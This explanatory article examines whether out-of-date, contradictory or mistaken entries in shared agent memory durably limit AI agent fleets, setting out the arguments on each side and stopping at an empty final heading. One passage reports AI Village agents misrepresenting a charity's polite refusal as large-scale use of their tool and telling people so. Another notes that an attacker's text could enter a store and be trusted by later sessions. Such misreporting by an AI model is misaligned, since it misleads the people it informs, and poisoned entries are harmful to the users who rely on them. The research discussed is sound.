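# Does the decay of shared memory put a lasting limit on what fleets of AI agents can learn together?

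## What shared agent memory is and how its entries go bad

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by using tools, such as reading files, running commands or querying a database, and deciding what to do next based on the results. Companies now run many agents side by side. Shared agent memory is a common store of text where these agents write down what they learn so that other agents can read it later. A lesson that took one agent an hour of trial and error to learn may then take the others only seconds to read. But some entries stop being true, some contradict each other, and some were wrong when an agent wrote them. People who build and study these systems disagree about how much this matters in the long run. Some expect it to keep holding back groups of agents however capable each agent becomes, while others see it as a maintenance problem that good design will solve.

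An *agent instance* is one running copy of a model working on a task, and a *fleet* is many instances working for the same operator or towards the same goals. A *shared memory store* is text, files or records outside the model that many instances read and at least one of them writes to. An *entry* is one item in the store, such as a fact, a lesson or a procedure. *Memory decay* happens when a store becomes less useful because it has entries that are out of date, contradictory or mistaken.

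### Why an agent needs a store

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Beyond the weights, an instance has only its context, which contains its instructions, its task and the results of its tool calls. According to *Using agent memory*, documentation from the AI company Anthropic for its agent platform, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent loses any state it has built up when the session ends. Two instances of the same model therefore start with the same trained knowledge, but neither learns what the other discovers while working. If one spends an afternoon discovering that a test suite fails unless some background service is running, the next will spend another afternoon discovering the same thing.

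*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces recurring reasoning errors to this statelessness. It defines agent memory as an external repository that connects the frozen knowledge in the weights to a changing environment. Because the environment changes, whatever an agent writes about it will eventually go out of date.

Shared agent memory can be very simple. On Anthropic's platform, a store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a directory, which it reads and writes with the same tools it uses for any other file. Several sessions can share one store, and each can read what the others write. A store holds at most 10,000 entries, after which new writes fail. The model doesn't change, so everything the agents learn is in the text.

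GitHub (2026) gives an example from Copilot, its coding assistant, which uses separate agents to write code, review it and help at the command line. The reviewing agent finds that a version number has to match in three files. It writes an entry with the rule, the reason for it, and citations to the three lines of code. When another agent later has to change the number in one file, it can read the entry and change the other two as well.

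### The memory cycle

Surveys cut the life of an entry into different numbers of stages. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use three: formation, evolution and retrieval. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also separates using an entry from finding it, and revising a store from organizing it. That gives five steps: writing, storing, retrieving, using and revising. The same paper expresses the change in the store as

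M(t+1) = T(M(t), e(t); π)

where M(t) is the store at time t, e(t) is the newest experience, π is the policy that governs what happens to that experience, and T is the resulting update. Because each state of the store grows out of the one before, a bad entry stays until some later step removes it.

An agent writes to shared memory from a *raw episode*, the unedited record of what it saw and did on one task. Raw episodes are long, so many systems keep only an extract. The system must then choose what to preserve before anyone knows which facts future tasks will need, a problem that Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call the "write-before-query barrier" in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. No later step can restore what the agent leaves out unless somebody kept the raw episode. The same is true of *provenance*, the record of who wrote an entry, when, and on what evidence. *Governed Shared Memory for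 Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats provenance as part of the write, along with the writing agent, the content, who may read it, and its place in time.

Stored entries may go through *consolidation*, in which many episodes or entries are rewritten as fewer, more general ones. The new entries take less compute to read and are easier to apply to new tasks, but they are less detailed. Hu and colleagues warn that merging can erase exceptions, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that it can also turn an accidental correlation into a general claim.

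Agents usually retrieve entries by converting the current query and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selecting the entries closest to the query. This closeness does not show whether an entry is true. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge can remain highly relevant by this measure, and that it often fails without any visible sign. Even when an agent retrieves a true entry, it may overlook it or apply it where it does not hold. For this reason, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* sets four conditions for learning: the record survives, the agent retrieves it, the agent uses it in its reasoning, and the results improve.

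Revising can mean correcting an entry, narrowing it, deleting it, or *revocation*, which takes a contradicted entry out of retrieval but keeps it in an archive. GitHub leaves most of this work to the agents that use the entries. Before an agent relies on an entry, it checks the cited lines of code, and if they contradict the entry, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. The system also deletes any entry unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a separate process, "dreaming", which runs on a schedule, goes through past sessions and stores, and reorganizes the entries. Such a process is a *curator agent*, which checks, merges, corrects and deletes entries while other agents do the tasks. Whoever revises an entry also has to check any summary that an earlier consolidation built on it, because correcting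 the entry does not correct the summary.

### Prices in cents, prices in dollars

Suppose a fleet maintains an online retailer's database. In March an instance sees 1999 listed for an item that sells for $19.99 and correctly records "prices are in cents". In June a migration, a planned change to the database's structure, converts the column to dollars, but nobody changes the entry. In July a revenue report comes out a hundred times too small, and a second instance looks at the table and records "prices are in dollars". In August a third instance looks at a few orders, finds that the discount was taken off before tax in each, and records "discounts apply before tax". The company does this only for seasonal sales, and takes vouchers off after tax.

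From June onwards the cents entry is a *stale entry*, meaning that it was true when written but no longer is. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives a testable definition. An observation is stale at a later step if it is still in the agent's context and no longer matches what a fresh reading of the same source returns. In the paper's example, also set in a shop, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100, someone lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. The definition concerns the context of a single run, but it also applies to shared memory when an entry has a source that an agent can read again, such as the price column. An entry like "the finance team wants its report on Mondays", which an agent picked up from a conversation, may have no such source.

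The discount entry is a *mistaken entry*, one that was false or too general when written. Different evidence, such as an order with a voucher, would expose the mistake. Rereading the source would not, because the handful of orders still looks the same as it did in August. A citation check might well miss it too. Mistaken entries also arise when an agent stores a hallucinated observation as fact or makes a rule out of one lucky success. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists both as sources of pollution.

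Contradiction, on the other hand, involves two entries. *TOKI* (2026), a proposal for handling conflicting facts in agent memory, defines two facts as contradictory when they have the same subject and predicate, different values, and overlapping periods of validity. The March instance put no end date on the cents entry, so from July it contradicts the dollars entry. If the cents entry included "until June", the two would not conflict, because each would be true of its own period. The contradiction resulted from staleness, but the cents entry was already stale before July, when no other entry contradicted it. The discount entry may never be contradicted. A system that looks only for conflicts would therefore catch the cents entry weeks after it began to do damage and could miss the discount entry altogether.

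A contradiction also doesn't show which entry to drop. The entries may disagree because of an error, a change over time, or a difference in context, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls for a different response to each. If the orders table had stayed in cents while the product table moved to dollars, both entries would be true once each named its table, and deleting either would lose information. A contradictory entry may also never be stored. When Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a memory service in production use, they found that a filter against near-duplicates could reject such an entry before the conflict detector had processed it. A filter like this might treat "prices are in dollars" as a duplicate of "prices are in cents" because only one word differs.

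Trusting the newest entry is an unreliable rule of thumb, because an entry's age doesn't determine whether it is true. If an instance had written the cents entry on the evening before the migration, the entry would have been stale within a day. "Customer numbers are never reused", written in the database's first week, may stay true for as long as the company exists. An instance working from an old backup in September could also record "prices are in cents" again, and the newest entry in the store would then be false from the start.

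Database designers deal with this by recording two kinds of time. Valid time is the period in which a fact holds in the world, and transaction time is the period in which the database contains it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes entries with four timestamps, a start and an end for each kind of time, which let a later reader tell a fact that was superseded from one that was always false. In the design of *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the database assigns transaction time itself, but the caller has to supply valid time. Valid time is harder to record because an agent or a person has to notice that a fact has changed, for example that prices stopped being in cents in June. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests the ability to notice such changes.

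Two other problems are easy to confuse with memory decay. First, retrieval gets harder as a store grows, even if every entry stays true. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) kept the needed evidence fixed, added only irrelevant sessions, and still found changes in reliability. Second, models can lose knowledge held in their weights when developers train them further. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a store outside the weights avoids it.

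### What "durably limits" could mean

The *lasting-brake view* holds that memory decay will keep limiting fleets even as models and tools improve. The *engineering view* holds that decay is a problem that design, tooling and curation effort can solve. Both sides accept that entries go bad, but they disagree about what counts as a limit, which has to be judged against some point of comparison.

The natural comparison is with the *no-memory baseline*, which is how well the same agent does with no stored experience. When GitHub ran this comparison on its users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83% without. For the reviewing agent, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without. The store helped in this case, where agents check entries before using them, but these figures don't show how the gain changes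 as a store ages. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring that by dividing the gain over the baseline after a delay and further experience by the initial gain. If memory first raises success from 60% to 80%, and months later raises it from 60% to only 70%, half of the gain is left.

However, agents with memory can do poorly for reasons other than decay. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared four methods of learning from past tasks against an agent with no memory and against simple retrieval of similar past tasks. The more elaborate methods could beat simple retrieval on web tasks, but several did worse than it on tool use. The researchers froze the stores before testing, so the shortfall probably had little to do with entries ageing. Isolating the effect of decay requires another run with a clean store, meaning the same store after someone has repaired every bad entry.

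In its weakest sense, "durably limits" means that the fleet performs worse than it would with a clean store, though it may still improve. For example, it might complete 70% of its tasks instead of 80%. Running the fleet with the actual store and with a clean one, side by side, would measure this gap directly. An operator who keeps measuring can also limit the loss by switching the store off if it does worse than the no-memory baseline.

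Decay can limit how many sound entries a shared memory holds. Suppose a fleet writes 50 sound entries a day and 1% of its sound entries go bad each day. The number of sound entries stops growing at 5,000, where losses equal additions. Halving the rate of loss only raises that limit to 10,000. But if what the fleet already knows helps it learn faster, additions may rise as the store grows. As long as additions outpace losses, the number of sound entries keeps growing, though more slowly than it would without decay. This number is not a measure of performance, since some entries matter far more than others. Evidence of a ceiling on performance would be a long run in which the fleet's performance flattens while the same fleet, with a store kept free of bad entries, keeps improving. Zhu and colleagues ran 10 memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and found an overall downward trend in accuracy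 on questions about earlier sessions. That is a worrying sign for reliability, but a test of recall cannot show whether a fleet that keeps learning new things reaches a ceiling.

The third meaning, and the one that makes the word "durably" matter, is a drag that survives better models and tools. To test for it, the same comparison with a clean store would be repeated over successive generations of models to see whether the gap closes. A fair test would upgrade the writer, the reader and the curator together, not only the agent that does the tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs, and a better reader cannot use a detail that a weaker writer left out. The comparison should also include cost. GitHub passed over a separate curation service partly because of what it would cost at the company's scale, and a fleet that matches the results of one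 with a clean store by spending half its budget on checking entries still carries a drag.

One of these meanings can apply to a fleet without the others. A fleet could permanently lose a tenth of its output to bad entries and never reach a ceiling, or it could be under a ceiling that next year's models lift. A lower level today, and even a ceiling today, would therefore do little to weaken the engineering view. The lasting-brake view is right only if the gap persists after the models and tools have improved.

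## The case that memory decay is a lasting brake

The lasting-brake view needs causes of decay that would still operate if every agent in the fleet read, reasoned and wrote much better. The most persuasive version of the argument has six premises:

1. The world changes, so every entry has a limited life.
2. The store does not contain the evidence that an entry has expired, so checking an entry means going back to the world.
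3. Checking takes effort that could go to new work.
4. Summarizing loses the conditions under which a lesson holds.
5. A fleet changes its own surroundings, so more agents make entries expire faster.
6. Human organizations have had strong incentives to solve this problem and have not escaped it.

No researcher or essayist appears to defend all six premises for fleets of AI agents. The position combines narrower claims, and some of the people who make them would reject the conclusion. If the world changes, the store itself doesn't show which memories have expired, and checking them takes substantial work, then the store needs upkeep for as long as anyone uses it. The premise about summarizing rules out avoiding this upkeep by condensing the store into a few general lessons that need little checking. If fleets also disturb their own surroundings, the upkeep grows with the fleet. The human record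 doesn't supply a mechanism, but it gives a reason to doubt that an easy fix exists.

### Why a store needs upkeep

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that stores the payment account linked to a friend's phone number. The number later passes to someone else, but the agent receives no message about the change and pays the wrong person.

*ERRAND* (2026), a proposal for maintaining agent memory on a limited budget, expresses the limited life of an entry as a probability. It breaks each entry into facts that an agent can check one at a time, and supposes that each fact lapses and returns at steady rates. If nobody looks, the probability q that the fact no longer holds changes over a time Δ as

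q(t+Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−κΔ)

where κ is the lapse rate plus the return rate, and q∞ is the lapse rate divided by κ. Take a fact that lapses at 1% a day and returns at 3% a day. Twenty-five days after an agent confirms it, there is a 16% chance that it no longer holds, and that chance eventually levels off at 25%.

So the first premise is too strong. Some facts become true again after lapsing, and others, such as the rules of a fixed file format, never lapse. The argument requires only that the entries a fleet relies on keep lapsing at an appreciable rate. It would fail if most of a store's value lay in entries that rarely lapse. To test this, someone would have to follow a sample of entries in working stores, record when each stopped being true, and weight each by how often agents used it. Benchmarks can't provide this evidence, because the researchers decide what changes and when.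 Ren and Zhang, for example, alter the database halfway through each run of six sessions. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), which tests agents that take over an existing store and can check only some of it, explicitly makes no claim about how common that situation is.

The same paper gives the clearest reason to think that a store's contents don't show when a memory has expired. In its experiment, an archived record from day 31 supports a one-line memory. In one version of the world a new record replaces the old one on day 68, and in the other nothing happens. The line in the store is identical in both, and its provenance still points correctly to the day-31 record. No reader, however capable, can tell two identical texts apart, so this premise doesn't depend on the weakness of present models. Ren and Zhang similarly point out that rules for revising a store when new information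 arrives never run if none arrives. In their tests, an agent with ordinary retrieval succeeded 83% of the time when the database hadn't changed and 18% when it had.

The premise is false wherever changes reach the store automatically. Liu and colleagues built Concord, which links each thing an agent has read to its source file and monitors that file for edits. On 40 tasks in which a file changed after the agent had read it, each of three models recovered the right answer in all 40 with Concord and in only 15 to 24 without it. Sometimes the store already contains evidence that an entry has expired. *STALE* presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies, without saying so, that an earlier entry no longer holds. Missing the implication is a failure of reasoning that better models may well overcome, so it is weak evidence for a lasting brake. The case for a lasting brake depends on the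 share of lapses that leave no trace in the store and trigger no notification before an agent relies on the entry.

Checking memory always takes some work, and the argument depends on how much. In *ERRAND*, the agent at each step either moves its task forward or uses actions to recheck, up to a cap. Ren and Zhang measured the cost for agents that stored each answer with the few facts it depended on and reread those facts before using the answer. After the database changed, these agents succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 69% for agents that had no memory and solved every task from scratch. The checking agents' cost per success was also 26% lower, so memory was still worth using despite the checks.

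To be sure which item in a large collection ranks first, an agent has to reread the whole collection. Ren and Zhang designed a shorter check, but it can miss an item that jumps to the top from far down. Simpler rules based on timestamps can fail too. According to *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark of outdated facts in agent memory, they usually put the current fact first if the timestamps are clean, but not for the facts that change most.

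Ordinary work could do much of the checking with almost no extra effort. In *ERRAND*'s model, an agent checks a fact without extra work whenever its task happens to take it past that fact. A busy fleet would confirm its most-used entries this way, although an entry that agents rarely need might stay unchecked until one needs it. Measuring the share of a fleet's computing that goes to checking as its store ages, and comparing that with what the entries save, would help test this premise.

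### What summaries leave out

A summarized lesson can lose the condition that limits it, as in the retailer's discount entry. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models lost such conditions when they repeatedly rewrote their experience into lessons, and that the overgeneral lessons misled agents on similar tasks. Keeping the raw episodes would preserve the conditions, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this can't be the long-term answer because the histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for new tasks.

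Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how memory decays in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals together using a group chat and shared documents. Each agent keeps a memory file and condenses it when it gets too long. After enough rounds, the conclusions remain without the doubts that went with them. When the charity Heifer International politely turned down a benefits checker that the agents had built, they treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful and wrote that into memory for future outreach. By the end they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an error in a stored lesson can also spread, because it shapes what an agent does next and the record of that behavior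 then goes into a new lesson.

Better models could undermine this premise more easily than the claim about invisible expiry. The agent writing a lesson often had access to the condition that limits it but left it out, so a better writer might include it. The premise would be false if models learned to state the limits of the lessons they write, or if agents could easily return to the raw episode whenever a lesson looked doubtful. A good test would have successive generations of models consolidate the same episodes into lessons, then compare agents that use those lessons with agents that use the raw episodes.

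Even a very good writer would face the write-before-query barrier, and a faithful summary passes on any flaws in its source material. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether an evaluator's biases reach later agents through memory even when consolidation is perfect. A bias about length reached them, but a bias about authority did not in any of 15 controlled runs.

### When agents change what other agents know

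If the retailer's fleet grows and carries out twenty migrations a month instead of one, its entries may go stale much faster. *Context Lake* (2026), a proposal for shared agent infrastructure, makes the general point that the context agents need "evolves as agents act". Liu and colleagues list edits by other agents as one reason that information an agent has read goes out of date.

More agents may also fill a shared store with more errors, which is a separate problem. *CoMem* (2026), which presents a memory design for teams of agents, found that ordinary shared memory sometimes did worse than no memory, and attributes this to unfiltered writing. On one set of planning tasks, the score fell from 67.8 without memory to 59.5 with a shared store. The paper's design, which admits only validated lessons to the shared store, beat the no-memory baseline. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares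 AI agent memory across a team*, reports similar worries among practitioners about that product. Its documentation describes no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have used. One practitioner expects shared memory to drift faster than a single agent's, because a stale entry reaches people "who never saw the session that produced it".

The premise that fleets disturb their own surroundings is in tension with the premise that expiry is invisible, because an operator can log what its own instances change. The agent that runs a migration can correct the cents entry in the same step, and Liu and colleagues note that watching only the edits agents make in a managed workspace takes fewer resources than watching every possible source of change. The lasting-brake view is therefore stronger where the changes come from somebody else's fleet, such as a supplier's agents that alter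 prices every hour without warning, or where an action has side effects that no agent notices.

Researchers could test the premise that shared memory goes out of date faster in larger fleets by running fleets of different sizes in the same environment and measuring how long entries stay true. The premise would be wrong if entries stayed true at least as long in larger fleets. It would be much weaker evidence of a lasting limit if the only entries with shorter lifetimes were those the fleet corrected as it worked.

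### The human precedent

The economist Robin Hanson gives the broadest version of the sixth premise on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says that most firms, software, legal systems and empires decay as they adapt to their circumstances. He thinks we know of no practical way to prevent this, and that people who imagine an everlasting superintelligence have not considered this decay.

Hanson, however, uses "rot" to mean a loss of flexibility, not a build-up of outdated records. In *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he responds to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who points out that Linux and the Apache web server have absorbed years of changes and that Linux has become far more flexible. Hanson says such systems last because their core design stays the same and people can add to it without changing the rest. A memory store may be more like Linux than like an aging firm, since an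 agent can usually replace one entry without touching the others, unless summaries already depend on it.

The sixth premise would be false if well-run organizations kept their knowledge current, and studies of how quickly firms lose knowledge can help test that. The premise could also be true of human organizations but irrelevant to agents. People leave, forget, guard what they know and find upkeep dull, and agents may do none of these things. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines a company where copies of a single AI fill every management post and have no conflicting aims. It is therefore useful to know why human organizations lose knowledge, as well as how fast.

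### A permanent cost or a ceiling

The weak version of the lasting-brake view is that decay imposes a permanent burden. This holds as long as the world keeps changing, stored memories go out of date without any sign in the store, and checking them takes effort. Hanson's one clear exception to rot involves such a burden. He suggests that generalist species have stayed adaptable for eons because evolution has kept them so, despite the large and continual burden of doing so.

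The stronger claim, that decay puts a ceiling on growth, is much harder to establish. A larger fleet also has more capacity to learn and check, so decay can cap growth only if losses rise fast enough to cancel that advantage. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether fleets shorten the life of their own entries.

The nearest thing to a proof of a ceiling is about retrieval. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, consider memories that retrieve items by similarity of meaning. They derive the chance that an item is still retrievable at time t as

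R(t) = exp(−μΛ(t))

where Λ(t) is the expected number of items that have arrived since, and μ is the fraction of them close enough in meaning to compete with it. If one new item in 10,000 competes, the chance is 37% after 10,000 arrivals and under 1% after 50,000. The researchers conclude that scale alone will not solve the problem.

This result falls short of the strong version, though. It concerns crowding in retrieval, not entries going bad. The researchers also stress that it shows that forgetting occurs, not how much, and that systems with exact records or an outside verifier escape it. The forgetting they measured in two similarity-based systems was also gentler, with average retention falling as a power of time (exponent 0.44 to 0.48). If a store gained items steadily and followed that curve, the number it could retrieve would still grow without limit, roughly with the square root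 of its age.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study decay more directly in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their agents answer questions from a store of records, write the answers back and cannot delete anything. When the store started with false records in it, runs tended to end either mostly clean or almost entirely false. With frontier models, 85% of runs ended almost entirely false, though the researchers had predicted fewer than half. Better models do not seem to lift this limit, but the result depends on the ban on deletion and on retrieving records at random. When the researchers ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended false changed by 50 percentage points. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) accepts that "append-only memory rots" and treats this as a reason to build software that merges, replaces or rejects entries as they arrive.

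### Who holds which part

Zhang and colleagues come closest to saying that better models will not help. In their tests, memory at first helped several frontier models, then helped less as updates accumulated, and they write that "greater capability moves the peak but does not remove the decline". But this describes "today's LLMs". They call faulty memory an open problem and expect reliable memory to come from models that can consolidate without overwriting their evidence. Barman and colleagues likewise call for new architectures. The weak version of the case has firmer support. *StaleBench* describes stale retrieval as a failure "every long-lived agent memory will meet" and measures the overhead of each repair, while Ren and Zhang conclude that reliable memory requires live checks, which add overhead.

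Kozobarich comes closest to making this case for whole populations of agents. She argues that more capable models may make better workers but won't automatically make better workplaces, because many of the failures in the AI Village emerge only when agents work together. Her evidence is field observation without controls, and by saying "automatically" she leaves open the possibility that better design could help. Hanson's claim extends to future artificial minds, but it is about flexibility.

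*Context Lake* shares a premise with the lasting-brake view, that context keeps changing as agents act, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that agents therefore need a shared memory that keeps up with the changes, and predicts that this memory will carry each breakthrough to every agent at once. It compares shared memory to writing and libraries, which let human knowledge compound reliably.

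## The case that memory decay is a solvable engineering problem

The engineering view can accept that entries will keep expiring and that somebody will always have to check them. A company's accounts need constant upkeep too, and few people think bookkeeping limits how large a company can grow. The view denies only that upkeep has to stay expensive or unreliable once agents do it. Its strongest version has six premises:

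1. An operator can copy curator agents at will, and they don't tire or have a motive to hoard what they know.
2. The operator can keep raw episodes, so an agent can rebuild a bad summary.
3. Databases and software development already have working techniques for provenance, versioning and revocation.
4. A correction to a shared store reaches every reader at once.
5. Better models make better curators.
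6. Present failures reflect neglect, because researchers have worked on storing and retrieving more than on revising.

If these premises hold, the labor and tools for upkeep are available, and there is reason not to read too much into poor results so far. The argument also assumes that a curator can recognize a bad entry, and that assumption is probably its weakest point.

### Who does the upkeep

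Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, said in a talk introducing the company's curation process that an agent in the middle of a task has little reason to tidy the shared memory. Agents work better with one clear objective, so one agent should do the task while another maintains the memory in the background, without slowing the work. The second agent can also compare many sessions. In a demonstration, a group of agents responded to alerts about a company's servers, and the curating agent found that several alerts had started exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor load elsewhere. The agents responding to the alerts had missed this pattern because each could read only its own session.

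Copying removes any shortage of curators, but every copy still costs money to run. Mahes answers that a fleet spreads this cost over all the agents that read the store. Suppose a check costs 10 cents, an entry has a 5% chance of being stale, and acting on a stale entry costs a dollar. For one reader, the check isn't worth it, because it prevents an expected loss of only 5 cents. If 100 instances will read the entry before the next check, the expected loss is $5 and the check is worth it. Checking entries that hardly any agents read still isn't worth it, however large the fleet is.

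The saving depends on corrections reaching every agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, writes on its platform stay in sync across all sessions that share a store, so nobody has to retrain staff or circulate a memo. But an instance that read an entry before it was corrected still has the old text in its context, and won't see the correction unless it rereads the entry. Wrong corrections also spread just as fast as right ones. Anthropic warns that an attacker's text could get into a store through a web page or a user's message, and that later sessions would then trust it. It recommends read-only access for any store that an agent doesn't need to change.

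Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at choosing what to write down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which models kept memory files while playing the video game Pokémon Red. According to Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026), one older model accumulated 413 files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. A Chinese news report on the same work, 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), puts the newer model's totals at nine files and four of the game's badges, against one badge for the older model. Many of the older model's notes soon went out of date, whereas the newer one saved plans and rules it had tested. But the newer model is presumably also a better player, so the badges don't show how much its notes helped.

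### The tools, applied to the retailer

Suppose the retailer's fleet had stored its March entry about prices as a structured record instead of a bare sentence:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict key | products table, price column, unit |
| Value | cents |
| Provenance | written March 14 by session 212, from an item listed as 1999 and sold at $19.99 |
| Source to watch | definition of the products table |
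| Recheck by | June 12 |
| Status | active |

The *conflict key* identifies what the entry is about. When an instance records in July that prices are in dollars, it uses the same key with a different value, so the system can flag the clash without comparing the wording of the two entries. If the orders table still uses cents, its entry has a different key, so the system raises no false alarm. This works only if agents file the same fact under the same key. Dolezal, Stein and Mangus (2026) discuss in *Agent Memory*, a webinar by the software company Dosu, how a stricter structure makes it easier to find what needs updating but forces agents to fit everything they learn into it.

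The *expiry date* requires an agent to check the column again by June 12. If the migration happened on June 2, the entry misleads readers for up to ten days. If a change is equally likely on any day, a 90-day limit leaves a stale entry in use for 45 days on average. A 30-day limit cuts that to 15 days but triples the number of checks. GitHub deletes entries that nobody has used for 28 days, but that rule never removes a false entry that agents use every day.

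A *check triggered by a change at the source* is faster. When the migration alters the products table, the database sends a notice, and a program flags for rechecking every entry that lists the table as its source. Dolezal and colleagues include this among the basic maintenance tools, with merged code changes as the trigger. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends "change streams", a database feature that lets a program subscribe to updates instead of repeatedly checking for them. The article promotes MongoDB, a database that offers this feature, but the mechanism is ordinary. This kind of check doesn't work for sources the operator can't monitor, such as a supplier's private price list.

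Once an agent has confirmed that prices are now in dollars, *revocation* changes the status of the cents entry and moves it to an archive. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent with memory did far better than one without memory if stale entries were retired, and worse if they were not. Someone who reanalyzes April's sales can still use the archived entry to learn that prices were in cents then. And when an instance working from an old backup records "prices are in cents" again in September, a curator can find the earlier revocation, with its date and reason, and reject the new entry.

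*Provenance* and *versioning* help with damage already done. On Anthropic's platform, every change to an entry creates a permanent version linked to the session that made it, and an operator can restore an earlier version. If the system also logs which sessions read an entry, the retailer can find the reports that relied on the cents entry after June 2. When two instances try to correct the same entry at the same time, each can submit a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text it read. The platform rejects the second write because the text no longer matches, and that instance has to read the entry again. According to O'Reilly's article, letting the last write silently replace the earlier one is almost never correct.

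The article compares agent memory today with multiuser software before databases, when every project had to invent its own way to keep shared records consistent. The comparison is fair for collisions, lost updates and recovery, but not for accuracy, because a database can reliably store a price that is wrong.

None of these tools would catch the retailer's mistaken rule that discounts always apply before tax, which only new evidence can expose.

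### Review between sessions

Anthropic and OpenAI both now have a form of "dreaming", the background review of past sessions. In Anthropic's version, documented in *Dreams*, the operator chooses a memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts. A model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds lessons it finds in the transcripts. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so the operator can compare the two and discard the new one if it is worse. A run takes minutes to a few hours, and the feature is still a research preview.

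For the retailer, an October review might include a session in which an instance handled a voucher order and saw that the discount came off after tax. The curator could compare that session with the August ones, in which every order came from a seasonal sale, and narrow the rule. If no instance had handled a voucher order, the transcripts would contain no evidence for correcting the rule.

Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value is also risky. If the most recent session used the old backup, that rule would restore "prices are in cents". The curator in Mahes's demonstration noted on one entry that it had verified the entry against what agents did. That check relies on transcripts, so it can miss any change made after the last transcript. A curator that can also query the live database can detect such a change without waiting for another agent to encounter it.

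If the transcripts are kept, a summary can be replaced or corrected. Mangus, a speaker in Dosu's webinar, said Dosu keeps the original inputs and summarizes from all of them each time to avoid the losses that build up when a model keeps rewriting its own summaries. According to 杨, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building in the Pokémon experiments and kept falling into the same trap until a dream compared the note with the session logs and corrected it.

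But rereading everything gets expensive. According to Anthropic's documentation, the cost of a dream is roughly proportional to the number and length of the transcripts. A fleet that rebuilt its summaries every week from its whole history would read 1 + 2 + ... + 52 = 1,378 weeks' worth of transcripts in a year, compared with 52 if it read each week's transcripts once. Each dream is also limited to 100 sessions, so a fleet with 1,000 sessions a day needs ten dreams to cover a single day, and no one dream covers all of it. A cheaper policy is to archive every episode and reopen only those behind an entry that somebody has reason to doubt. The store then needs good provenance to show which episodes those are.

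OpenAI's *Dreaming* concerns ChatGPT's memory of one person, not a store that a fleet shares. OpenAI says its older system of saved memories tended to go stale. In its example, the new system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This case is easy because the entry includes the date when it will stop being true, which the retailer's cents entry did not. OpenAI also reports cutting the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which is more useful for the engineering view. If the computing needed for curation keeps falling like that, a permanent need for upkeep matters much less.

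### Neglect or difficulty

The best evidence that researchers have neglected memory maintenance is *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry information from one session to the next. It classified 435 works and found that they concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or letting information go. The survey follows each stored item through a cycle that includes writing, validating, retrieving, updating, forgetting and rolling back. It calls validation "the missing gate" and rollback "the rarest capability". Researchers study how to revise an entry, but they have paid much less attention to how a revision should reach anything that agents derived from the original entry.

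The researchers call their collection a scoped map of the field, not a complete census, so a different search could change the exact balance. The broad pattern fits what practitioners report. Bronsdon writes that getting memories into AI systems is mostly solved and that the remaining work is keeping them true. Two weeks after he first gave his own agent a memory, it told him that a vendor's approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier.

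However, a count of papers measures how much attention a problem gets, and someone who thinks decay is a lasting limit can explain the same count by how hard the problems are. Researchers may prefer retrieval because it is easier to improve and to score, since the right passage either comes back or it doesn't. Validation may be missing because it often needs evidence from outside the store. Stein, the chief executive of Dosu, which sells a product that maintains memory, calls maintenance "arguably the hardest part of memory".

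Another reason for the gap is that most of these stores are new, and nobody can watch a store age until it has existed for a while. OpenAI introduced its first version of dreaming in April 2025, and Anthropic followed in May 2026. Neglect and difficulty could both be real causes, but progress now that large companies are working on revision should show which matters more. If neglect was the main cause, performance on changed facts should improve quickly, as retrieval did once people worked on it. If several years of serious effort barely improve it, the engineering view will lose its main explanation for present failures.

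### Who holds the view

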